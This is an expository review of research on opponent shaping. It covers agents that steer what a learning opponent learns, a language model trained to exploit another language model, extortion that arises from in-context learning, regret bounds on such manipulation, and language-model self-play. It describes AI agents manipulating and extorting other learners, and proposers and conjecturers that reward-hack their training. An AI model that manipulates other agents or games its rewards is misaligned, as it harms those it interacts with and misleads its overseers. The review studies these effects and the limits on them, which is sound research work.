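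But an agent can also score well by preventing its opponent from learning. In Coin Game, another grid game, each player earns 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS earned 44.26 there against −24.62 for a PPO learner. Khan and colleagues warn that an experienced agent can reach every coin before a beginner does, so the beginner gets no useful rewards and doesn't improve. M-FOS's opponent did learn to pick up more coins of its own colour, which suggests some shaping, but a high score in this game doesn't prove it alone.

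### Influencing where an opponent aims

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) used a simpler approach with an air-hockey robot. The robot learned how its own behaviour affected its opponent's future strategy, which it modelled with a compact summary instead of predicting every movement. It then used this model to influence where its opponent aimed.

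Lu and colleagues class this method as opponent modelling and argue that such methods can't actively shape how an opponent learns. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as learning. Getting an opponent to aim elsewhere on the next shot is much easier than steering a neural network through many weight updates, but in both cases the agent acts now to change how its opponent plays later. The experiment mainly contributes a physical example of this, since most work on opponent shaping uses simulated games.

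### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these ideas to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose its move by producing a single token, such as C or D. The ordinary learner saw the rules and the previous round. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome, such as mutual cooperation, had occurred.

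The two models played episodes of 20 rounds, and the ordinary learner updated its weights with PPO after each episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total reward over all five. It had no access to the other model's weights and could influence them only through its moves.

The team trained five pairs for each game and then had each pair play its game 100 more times. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point, two ordinary learners each ended at 1.00. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until it was defecting almost every time. The opponent kept cooperating, although it could have scored about 1 by defecting too.

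The result held when the team changed the opponent's initial chance of cooperating to roughly 75%, 50% or 25%, with the shaper averaging at least 3.95 in each case. In a separate control, an ordinary learner given extra information about past rounds didn't achieve the same effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the result.

These scores come from games between a shaper and the opponent it trained with, so they don't show whether the opponent became worse against other players too. A learner that almost always cooperates may also try defecting too rarely to discover that it would score higher by doing so. If so, part of the shaper's success came from PPO's poor exploration.

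### Gains in a zero-sum game

For programs like AlphaGo, the results in matching pennies are more relevant than those in the prisoner's dilemma. Both games are zero-sum, so an agent can't offer its opponent a better deal. These are the average payoffs per round of several agents against naive learners:

| Agent | Average payoff | What the agent could observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA, tested by Lu and colleagues | 0.02 | The opponent's policy and learning rule |
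| M-FOS, tested by Lu and colleagues | 0.20 | Both players' policies |
| M-FOS, tested by Khan and colleagues | 0.8 | Play in the current and previous episodes |
| Good Shepherd, tested by Khan and colleagues | 0.0 | The previous round only |
| Shaper | 0.9 | Play in all episodes against the same opponent |
| ShapeLLM's shaper | 0.99 | The previous round and counts of earlier outcomes |

An average of 0.20 means winning 60% of rounds, and 0.99 means winning more than 99%. The opponents could have secured an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin. In ShapeLLM's tests, the opponent averaged −0.99, whereas two ordinary learners both stayed close to 0. The two M-FOS scores come from games against different kinds of naive learner. Lu and colleagues' learner followed exact gradients, while Khan and colleagues' learner used PPO on sampled games, which may have made it easier to exploit.

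Good Shepherd, an earlier method, has no memory beyond the previous round, so its strategy is the same in every episode. An opponent eventually learns to beat any fixed strategy other than random play. To stay ahead, an agent has to change its play as the opponent learns. Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS doing this by leading the naive learner's policy around in a cycle, always one step ahead of it.

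This makes it hard to distinguish changing what an opponent learns from exploiting a weakness it already has. The naive learner's policy keeps changing, but it changes by a fixed, predictable rule, which M-FOS exploits. Pairs of naive learners also tend to end up with nearly deterministic strategies in this game, so some of the weakness would probably have appeared without shaping. How much an agent can gain this way depends on how its opponent learns, and no-regret learners limit their losses.

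These gains would be much harder to achieve in Go. A policy in matching pennies has at most a few probabilities, so one update can noticeably change the player's behaviour. The agent also gives up just one round to make a teaching move, whereas a Go program might have to lose whole games on purpose to teach its opponent one bad habit.

### Steering that helps both sides

Shaping can benefit both players when their interests partly overlap. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each over ten runs, and in nine of those runs both ended up hunting hares. When one of the players was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper was just as selfish as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it taught its opponent to hunt stags because it needed a partner to catch one.

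Their cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence, because they changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The shaper then averaged 5.88 and the ordinary learner 2.86, compared with 1 each without shaping. So a designer can use shaping to lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but only by first changing the shaper's payoffs to favor cooperation.

Two other methods encourage reciprocity without LOLA's second derivatives. LOQA, from 2024, works through the opponent's estimates of what each action will earn. An opponent that seeks reward will choose an action more often if the agent makes it pay better. Advantage Alignment, from 2025, turns a similar idea into a small change to the policy gradient. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, which for two players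 is

A* = A₁ + βγ · S · A₂

A₁ is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better the current actions are for it than its average from that position. A₂ is the same quantity for the opponent. S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages, with older ones discounted. β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is the usual discount factor. Training uses A* in place of A₁.

Suppose βγ is 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and 0.8 for the opponent. If the game has gone well for the agent and S is 2, then A* = −0.3 + 0.5 · 2 · 0.8 = 0.5, and training makes this generous action more likely. If S is −2, A* is −1.1 and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to withhold benefits when they haven't. In a zero-sum game, A₂ is always −A₁, so the formula only multiplies the agent's own advantage by 1 − βγS and can't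 lead both sides to a better result.

Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. At the default settings, even investors who cared almost entirely about climate scores made little difference to the outcome, so there was hardly a dilemma to solve. The team created a dilemma by making spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then produced more total wealth than ordinary PPO agents, which Duque and colleagues attribute to more strategic spending on mitigation. The result supports using the method to solve social dilemmas, but it is weak evidence about real climate policy.

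The evidence for both methods also needs independent confirmation. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier methods before entering them in a tournament. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which failed these checks. M-FOS passed, and Shaper fell slightly short of its published result in the prisoner's dilemma.

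### A learning rule that nobody wrote by hand

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, searches for a learning rule instead of a policy. After each match, a separate network takes the agent's record of play, including how often the opponent cooperated in each situation and what the agent earned, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. The team trained this network to maximise the agent's reward over 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and two nearly constant strategies. They also trained opponents to exploit the rule and added them to this group. After training, they stopped updating the network and tested it on new matches, in which it used only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

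In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The naive learner could see DUOS's exact policy when it updated its own, so knowing an opponent's current policy isn't enough to protect a learner from what the opponent will do next.

The team then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. This is some of the clearest evidence that an agent's changing play can alter what its opponent learns. If DUOS's final policy had been enough to make the naive learner cooperate, the learner should have cooperated about as often in the replay as in the original matches.

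DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds, but the same rule exploited a naive learner. Testing a shaping agent only in self-play could therefore make it look harmless.

DUOS didn't learn to shape its opponent in Coin Game. The game's state space is too large for the original design, so the experiment used a version that could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient update. This version learned to leave the update almost unchanged. The method may do better with a more flexible rule, but so far it has clearly succeeded only in games with two actions per player.

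### Extortion from ordinary training

The designers of all these agents wanted to influence an opponent's learning, or at least rewarded success over many of the opponent's updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a more ordinary procedure can produce the same behaviour. They used sequence models, which choose each action based on everything that has happened so far in the game. Such a model can adapt to its opponent during a game without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

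The team first trained a model against many randomly generated strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. It learned to identify the kind of opponent it faced and move towards a best reply within a 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a second model against it to maximise its own reward. The second model learned extortion. It exploited the first model's tendency to adapt and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms.

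This weakens the protection that comes from crediting each game separately. If an opponent adapts within a game, an agent can teach it something in the early rounds and benefit in the later ones, all within the period that training credits. Freezing the opponent's weights doesn't prevent this. The first model was a frozen opponent, because its rule for responding to past play never changed, but that rule included learning from the current game, so the second model could exploit the first by teaching it.

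When two models that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. Weis and colleagues got the same result without separate training stages by having models play half their games against each other and half against random strategies. The variety of opponents seems essential. Models that trained only against each other ended up defecting, as did models that were told which opponent they faced and so didn't need to work it out.

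The experiment covers only the prisoner's dilemma, where two extortioners can both do better by cooperating than by both defecting. Two agents that learned to steer each other in a zero-sum game would have no way to both do better.

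## How much a learning opponent can lose to steering

ShapeLLM's shaper won more than 99% of its rounds of matching pennies, although its opponent could have broken even by tossing a coin. Some simple learning rules would have protected the opponent almost as well. In a zero-sum game, there is a proven limit on the total that a player using one of these rules can lose, even to an agent that knows the rule and plans every move around it.

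### A limit set by regret

A learner's regret is how much more it would have scored by playing the best single action in every round, against the same opponent moves. Suppose a learner finishes 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a score of −20, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If always playing paper would have scored 10, and always playing rock or scissors would have scored no more than that, its regret is 30. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

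*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a short proof that an agent in a zero-sum game can earn at most TV + R over T rounds, where V is the value of the game and R is the learner's regret.

1. Count how often the agent chose each action over the T rounds. These frequencies form a mixed strategy, and no mixed strategy guarantees the agent more than V. So the learner has some single action that holds the agent to an average of V or less against those frequencies.
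2. If the learner had played that action in every round, the agent would have earned at most TV, and the learner at least −TV.
3. The learner actually earned R less than its best single action would have, so it earned at least −TV − R.
4. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the agent earned at most TV + R.

This proof does not depend on the order of the agent's moves. The limit therefore applies to an agent that sacrifices early rounds to teach the learner a bad habit, as well as to one that exploits mistakes the learner was already making.

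### Rock-paper-scissors over 10,000 rounds

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so everything an agent can earn comes from the learner's regret. That can be a great deal. Take a learner that adds up what each hand would have earned so far and plays the hand with the highest total, choosing rock if rock is among the tied leaders. An agent can beat it by repeating paper, rock, scissors:

| Round | Learner plays | Agent plays | New totals for rock, paper, scissors |
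| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 0, 0, 0 |

After three rounds the totals are level, so the learner goes back to rock and the cycle starts again. The agent wins all 10,000 rounds, even though the learner plays each hand about a third of the time, which would be safe if the order were random. This rule is called fictitious play. The theorems on its convergence to equilibrium apply only to how often each hand is played, so they don't rule out losses to an agent that can predict the next move.

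The same rule works well against an opponent that isn't trying to steer it. de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, point out that the rule's regret depends on how often the leading action changes. If the other player draws its moves at random from fixed probabilities and one reply is best on average, the leader eventually stops changing, whereas in the paper, rock, scissors cycle it changes every round.

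A learner can protect itself by reacting less sharply and choosing at random. The multiplicative-weights rule, also known as Hedge, plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η · total), where the total is again what that action would have earned so far and η is the step size. The rule is almost the same as playing the leader when η is very large, and it hardly reacts to the totals when η is very small.

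For payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound that de Rooij and colleagues derive becomes

R ≤ ln K / η + ηT / 2

where K is the number of actions. The first term is the cost of learning too slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds. The two are equal when η = √(2 ln K / T). With three hands and 10,000 rounds, that makes η about 0.0148, so a hand gains about 1.5% in weight for each point it would have earned. Each term is then about 74. The learner loses at most about 148 points, or 0.015 a round, on average over its own random choices. Luck alone typically moves the total by about 80 points in either direction.

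This tuning requires the length of the game to be known in advance. If it isn't, the learner can shrink its step size as the game goes on. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound for one such schedule, which works out to about 210 points here.

The paper, rock, scissors cycle still earns something against multiplicative weights, and how much depends heavily on the step size:

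| Learner | What the cycle earns in 10,000 rounds | Most that any agent could earn, by the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0148 | About 50 | 148 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | About 340 | 511 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | About 3,300 | 5,001 |
| Always plays the leader | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At the smallest of these step sizes, the learner's probabilities stay within half a percentage point of a third throughout the cycle. The agent is steering the learner, but another player could gain little by exploiting the learner's strategy.

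The bound also limits the plan of losing 20 games of Go to win the next 80, which came out 60 points ahead. As a crude model, suppose the opponent chooses only whether to run from ladders in each game, using well-tuned multiplicative weights. Over 100 games with a value of 0, no plan could then earn an expected total of more than about 12 points.

### How much of the margin an agent can collect

The bound is only an upper limit. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study how close an agent can get to this limit when the agent knows the game, the learner's rule and the step size. They cover a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights and a version of gradient descent, all with a constant step size. An agent can always secure TV by playing an equilibrium strategy, so they measure its surplus above TV and find two ways to earn one.

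The first way for the agent to gain from a learning opponent is to play the equilibrium strategy in every round. The learner initially gives some weight to bad actions, and the agent benefits until the learner drops them. This surplus grows in proportion to the number of bad actions divided by η, the learner's step size, because a learner with a smaller step size takes longer to drop them. It's hard to call this manipulation, since the agent is playing well and the learner improves. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent gains nothing this way, because the equilibrium strategy is to play at random and every hand is an equally good reply to that.

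The second way is to alternate between two mixed strategies that average out to the equilibrium one. The best reply to each is different, and the learner keeps leaning towards the one that was best in the previous round. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, one mix plays rock five times in nine and the other plays it once in nine, and both split the rest equally between paper and scissors. The surplus from alternating grows in proportion to ηT. The three-hand cycle exploits the same delay but earns more. With η at 0.0148, alternating would earn about 5 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 for the cycle.

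A larger step size for the learner reduces what an agent can gain by waiting but increases what it can gain by alternating. The learner does best with a step size proportional to 1/√T, and its losses then grow in proportion to √T, as in the regret bound. So the bound has the right order of growth, at least against an agent that knows this much about the learner.

The proof for alternating play applies to most large games with random payoffs, but the surplus it guarantees is less than a millionth of ηT even when each player has only three actions. The gains in the experiments were much larger, but the learner in those experiments could see what every action would have earned. The pattern was much less clear when the learner saw only the results of its own actions.

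In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) had already found that a constant strategy is best against replicator dynamics, the version of multiplicative weights in which the learner adjusts continuously instead of once a round. This strategy earns the agent at most ln K / η above the value of the game. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis explain that varying the strategy doesn't help because the agent's total payoff against a continuous learner depends only on its average play.

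Assos and colleagues show that an agent can earn at most ηT/2 more against a learner that adjusts once a round than against one that adjusts continuously. In rock-paper-scissors, a constant strategy earns nothing, because the learner starts at the safe mix and moves only towards better replies. The agent can therefore earn at most ηT/2, or about 74 of the 148 points, all from the delay between its move and the learner's response. The simple cycle collects about two thirds of that maximum.

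*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) works out the agent's best plan exactly for games with two actions per player. The agent repeats one fixed cycle of actions, apart from a short stretch at the end. This cycle differs from always taking the best immediate payoff, so some planning helps. But the cycle's length depends only on the payoffs, so making the game longer doesn't make a long period of sacrifice worthwhile.

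### When the learner's loss isn't the agent's gain

Low regret alone protects a learner less in games that aren't zero-sum. The natural benchmark in these games is the Stackelberg value, the most an agent can earn per round by announcing its strategy and letting the other player choose its best reply. Ahmadi and colleagues used this benchmark to measure deception. If several replies are equally good for the other player, the definition assumes it chooses the one that is best for the agent. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game.

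Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs. Whether it can get substantially more depends on how the learner learns. They call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose past total is clearly behind the leader's. Multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are several other standard no-regret rules. An agent can push all of them past the Stackelberg value in the following game, where each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the learner's:

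| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Agent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the original, the 0.1 is a smaller number that shrinks as the game gets longer.)

The agent's preferred outcome is to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives the agent a payoff of 2. But if the agent announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the agent gets −2. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever reply the learner chooses. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

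Suppose the agent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for another 5,000, against a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total. In the first half, the learner settles on Left and the agent earns about 0. Left ends that half with a total of 500, Right with 0 and Mid with −5,000. When the agent switches to Bottom, Left loses a point a round and falls behind Right after 500 rounds. Mid is now the best reply and gains a point a round, but it takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right for about 4,500 rounds, and the agent earns about 9,000 over the game, or 0.9 a round. A multiplicative-weights learner switches more gradually, so the agent earns somewhat less against it in a game of this length.

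Much like a pool shark, the agent builds up a record in early play that misleads the learner later. The learner still has no regret, because it earned about 0 over the whole game and would also have earned 0 by always playing Right or always playing Mid.

### Learners that an agent can't push past the benchmark

The learner in this example could have noticed its mistake by looking only at the rounds in which it played Right. The agent played Bottom in all of them, so playing Mid instead would have earned the learner about 4,500 more points. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake as the extra points a learner would have earned by replacing each action with its best substitute every time it played that action. For example, it might replace every Right with Mid and leave every Left alone. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose average swap regret goes to zero.

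Deng and colleagues prove that no agent can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner. In the rounds where the learner played Right, Right must have been close to the best reply to the agent's average play in those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have swap regret. That average play is therefore like an announced strategy that got its best reply, so the agent earned about the Stackelberg value or less in those rounds. The same holds for the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid, and therefore for the whole game.

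If the learner has only two actions, having no regret is enough. Its only swaps are to replace everything with the first action, replace everything with the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so it is small when both of those gains are small. This is why the example needed a third action.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. If a learning rule can end up with swap regret R, there is some game in which an agent can earn R/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows. That game is built for the particular learning rule and may give the agent an enormous number of actions, so the result doesn't mean that every game has this weakness. Some learning rules guarantee low swap regret. Their bound grows with √T, as the bound for ordinary regret does, but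 it rises faster with the number of actions.

The no-regret guarantee that protects a learner from extortion in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma also keeps it from the lasting cooperation that some shaping agents achieved. Defecting in this game yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Regret is calculated as if the other player's moves would have stayed the same, so each time a learner cooperates, its regret for not having always defected grows by 1. A no-regret learner therefore has to stop cooperating almost entirely, even with a tit-for-tat partner that would reward continued cooperation.

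An agent may also have trouble finding the best way to steer a learner. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that this problem is hard when the learner uses multiplicative weights and the game need not be zero-sum. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose total payoff comes within a certain small fraction of T of the best possible. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game in which finding a good sequence of moves amounts to finding a good route.

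The theorem gives a learner little protection, because it is about the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and because an agent can do damage without the best plan. Switching from Top to Bottom halfway through, for example, takes no difficult computation. Researchers have also found efficient plans for particular cases, including some auctions and games with two actions per player.

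### Deep networks have no such guarantee

The zero-sum bound holds for any opponent, including a neural network. If an agent averages 0.9 per game above the value of the game against a network, the network's regret is at least 0.9 per game. However, there is no proof that a network's regret will be small.

Multiplicative weights keeps a total for every action. In Go, it would need a total for every complete strategy, or at least every strategy the network could represent. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. The regret bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, but for about the first 22 million games it would still exceed the most a player can lose. The learner would also have to work out how each setting would have done in every game, which is impossible.

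Training by gradients avoids this computation but loses the guarantee, for one reason that is visible with just two actions. Under multiplicative weights, each point of difference between the actions' payoffs shifts their log-odds by the same amount, whatever their current probabilities. Under a policy gradient, that amount is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the actions, so at 99% the shift is about a twenty-fifth of its size at 50%. A network that plays a bad move almost every time is therefore slow to shift away from it, and it rarely tries the alternative.

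The theorems don't show whether an agent would succeed in steering a deep network, or how much the network would lose.

In matching pennies, ShapeLLM won an average of 0.99 points a round after training, which Garcia Segura and colleagues measured over 2,000 rounds for each pair of agents. Its opponent therefore lost about 1,980 points. In that many rounds, a well-tuned multiplicative-weights learner would lose at most about 53 points on average, or 0.026 a round. ShapeLLM's opponent could lose more because PPO gave it no such guarantee and its choices had become predictable.

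The pattern of play suggests how the opponent lost so much. The rounds split evenly between both players showing heads and both showing tails, so the opponent would have broken even by always showing heads. Its regret was therefore about 0.99 a round, exactly as much as the bound requires. The opponent could see only the previous round when it chose. If it had learned to switch after every loss, for example, it would have shown heads and tails equally often, but the shaper could have predicted each move.

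Play settled into this pattern during training, while the opponent was still updating its weights, so the opponent's losses weren't only due to being tested after it had stopped learning. The shaper also did about equally well against different starting strategies, averaging between 0.96 and 0.99 whether the opponent began by showing heads about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

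## Self-play in language models, where one role sets another's reward

ShapeLLM trained one language model to exploit another, but most self-play with language models aims to make a model better at reasoning or harder to trick without collecting more human data. The model usually plays two roles, such as writing problems and solving them, and its behaviour in one role affects its reward in the other. The source of the reward determines whether one role could gain when the other performs worse.

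### Games scored by their rules

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to AlphaZero. It trains language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which player it is. The game's rules determine the winner, and there is no reward until the game ends.

Some roles are easier than others. In tic-tac-toe, for example, moving first is an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts that average from each new reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

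Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The same model reached 39.7% when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. None of the tests involves playing against the training partner, so weakening that partner can't explain the gain.

Sharing weights probably protects SPIRAL less than it protects AlphaZero, because SPIRAL's network receives its role as input. It could in principle play well as the first player and badly as the second. But training on the second player's losses also pushes it to play that role better. Also, no update rewards a move for the result of a later game. The negotiation game may leave more room for one player to steer the other, because a language model can adapt to what it read earlier in the same game.

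### What a proposer earns

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the opponent with a proposer that writes tasks for a solver, with one model playing both roles. Each task consists of a Python program, an input and the output, and the solver must work out the one that is missing. Python runs the program to establish the correct output and later checks the solver's answer, so neither role can decide what counts as correct.

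The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

(Both roles also lose points for badly formatted output.)

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method that works without running code. Their proposer, called the Challenger, writes mathematics questions and starts as a separate copy of the same model as the Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger earns

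r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before that penalty, the two formulas give these rewards:

| Solver's success rate, or agreement in R-Zero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When the solver's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the proposer's reward rises by 0.4 in Absolute Zero and by 0.8 in R-Zero. The proposer can cause this drop by writing harder tasks for the same solver. But it would gain as much if it kept writing the same tasks and the solver got worse at them, because each reward formula contains only the success rate, which depends on both the task and the solver.

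The formula used by Zhao and colleagues gives higher rewards for harder tasks until the solver starts to fail every attempt, although they say that tasks of moderate difficulty get the highest reward. With eight attempts per task and a true success rate of q, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸. This peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

R-Zero's formula measures how often the Solver's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A Solver that gives the same wrong answer ten times has p = 1, so the Challenger earns nothing. The Challenger therefore benefits only when the Solver is inconsistent.

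A solver could also try to steer its proposer. Suppose it solves 10% of the proposer's geometry tasks and 50% of its algebra tasks. If the solver stopped solving geometry tasks, the proposer in Absolute Zero would earn nothing for them and learn to write more algebra tasks. The solver would lose 0.1 on each geometry task at first, then gain 0.4 on each one replaced by an algebra task.

Neither design rewards a role for this kind of influence. Absolute Zero scores a task by the current solver's attempts at it. R-Zero freezes the Solver while the Challenger trains for five steps, then freezes the Challenger while the Solver trains for 15. The Challenger's questions can change the Solver during those 15 steps, but the updates that taught the Challenger to write those questions came before them.

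### Harder questions or a weaker solver?

Both methods improved their models. Absolute Zero's model scored an average of 1.8 points higher on coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on human-written questions. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score by 6.49 points after three rounds.

Huang and colleagues also tested Solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds, which helps show why the Challenger's questions became harder to answer. They took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct:

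| Questions written in | Solver from round 1 | Solver from round 2 | Solver from round 3 | Labels that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

Down each column, the Solver stays the same while the questions change, and the scores fall. Across each row, the questions stay the same, and the round-3 Solver does at least as well as the round-1 Solver. So the questions got harder, and there is no sign that the Solver got weaker. With 200 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, and GPT-4o makes mistakes. The team was studying difficulty, but the results are still useful evidence against manipulation in the first three rounds.

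The comparison stops before the fourth round, when the Solver's mathematics score fell from 49.12 to 46.52. Smaller models started to decline earlier. A weaker Solver may have made the Challenger's job easier at that point, but the results don't show whether it did.

The labels also got worse, because the Solver's most common answer is wrong more often on harder questions. In a second check, with Gemini marking the answers, the share of correct labels fell from 71.0% to 42.2% over four rounds. Bad labels don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model less diverse and amplifies its biases.

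The team also tried using one network for both roles. Its score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Only 63.4% of its first-round labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate networks. The team suspects that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. With shared weights, there is no separate proposer to benefit from a weaker solver, but sharing seems to make the solver's errors worse when the solver also supplies the labels.

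### Tasks that stay hard because they teach nothing

A proposer can drift towards useless tasks even if training never credits it for keeping the solver weak. Suppose it writes short algebra problems and long, messy ones, and the solver gets half of each kind right. After some training, the solver gets 90% of the short problems right but still 50% of the messy ones. Under Absolute Zero's formula, a short problem now gives the proposer a reward of 0.1 and a messy one gives 0.5. The proposer therefore writes more messy problems, even though the solver learned nothing from them.

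This may help explain what happened in the long training runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The task was to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. The conjecturer, which wrote new theorems, and the solver were separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The conjecturer's reward was similar to Absolute Zero's, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch earned nothing.

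When that was the whole reward, more than 80% of the conjecturer's theorems ended up with conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times their usual length. The solver could prove more of the new theorems, but this didn't help it prove the targets. Bailey and colleagues project that it would eventually have proved 65.5% of the targets, compared with 67.1% when a frozen copy of the original model also scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity. That gap of 1.6 points is small, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

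Bailey and colleagues call the drift reward hacking, which fits the evidence better than manipulation does. The conjecturer found theorems that scored well without being useful, but the solver still did better than one trained without a conjecturer. Freezing the conjecturer from the start gave worse results than letting it drift, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen conjecturer wrote. According to Bailey and colleagues, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model as the conjecturer.

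A conjecturer may not need a reward for the solver's failures. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat the two roles as cooperating. They prove that if related theorems are well enough connected, a conjecturer that moves among them at random can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do. They also propose a measure of diversity to counter the drift towards artificial theorems.

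### What running the code prevents

Python protects Absolute Zero in two ways. It checks whether a proposed program works before the task enters training, and it supplies the answers that determine the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these protections. One model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, using a different prompt for each role. In some runs, a program entered training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, any readable program could enter.

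With this check, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% before training to between 67% and 71% by the end. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward the team tried.

The collapse happened in two ways. Some solvers earned reward for agreeing with their own other answers, much as in R-Zero. They learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to 1 while their accuracy was close to 0. Other solvers earned reward only for matching Python's output. They failed because training filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number, so they learned little from the reward.

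When the check let through just 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until the check let through a much larger share, so a designer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

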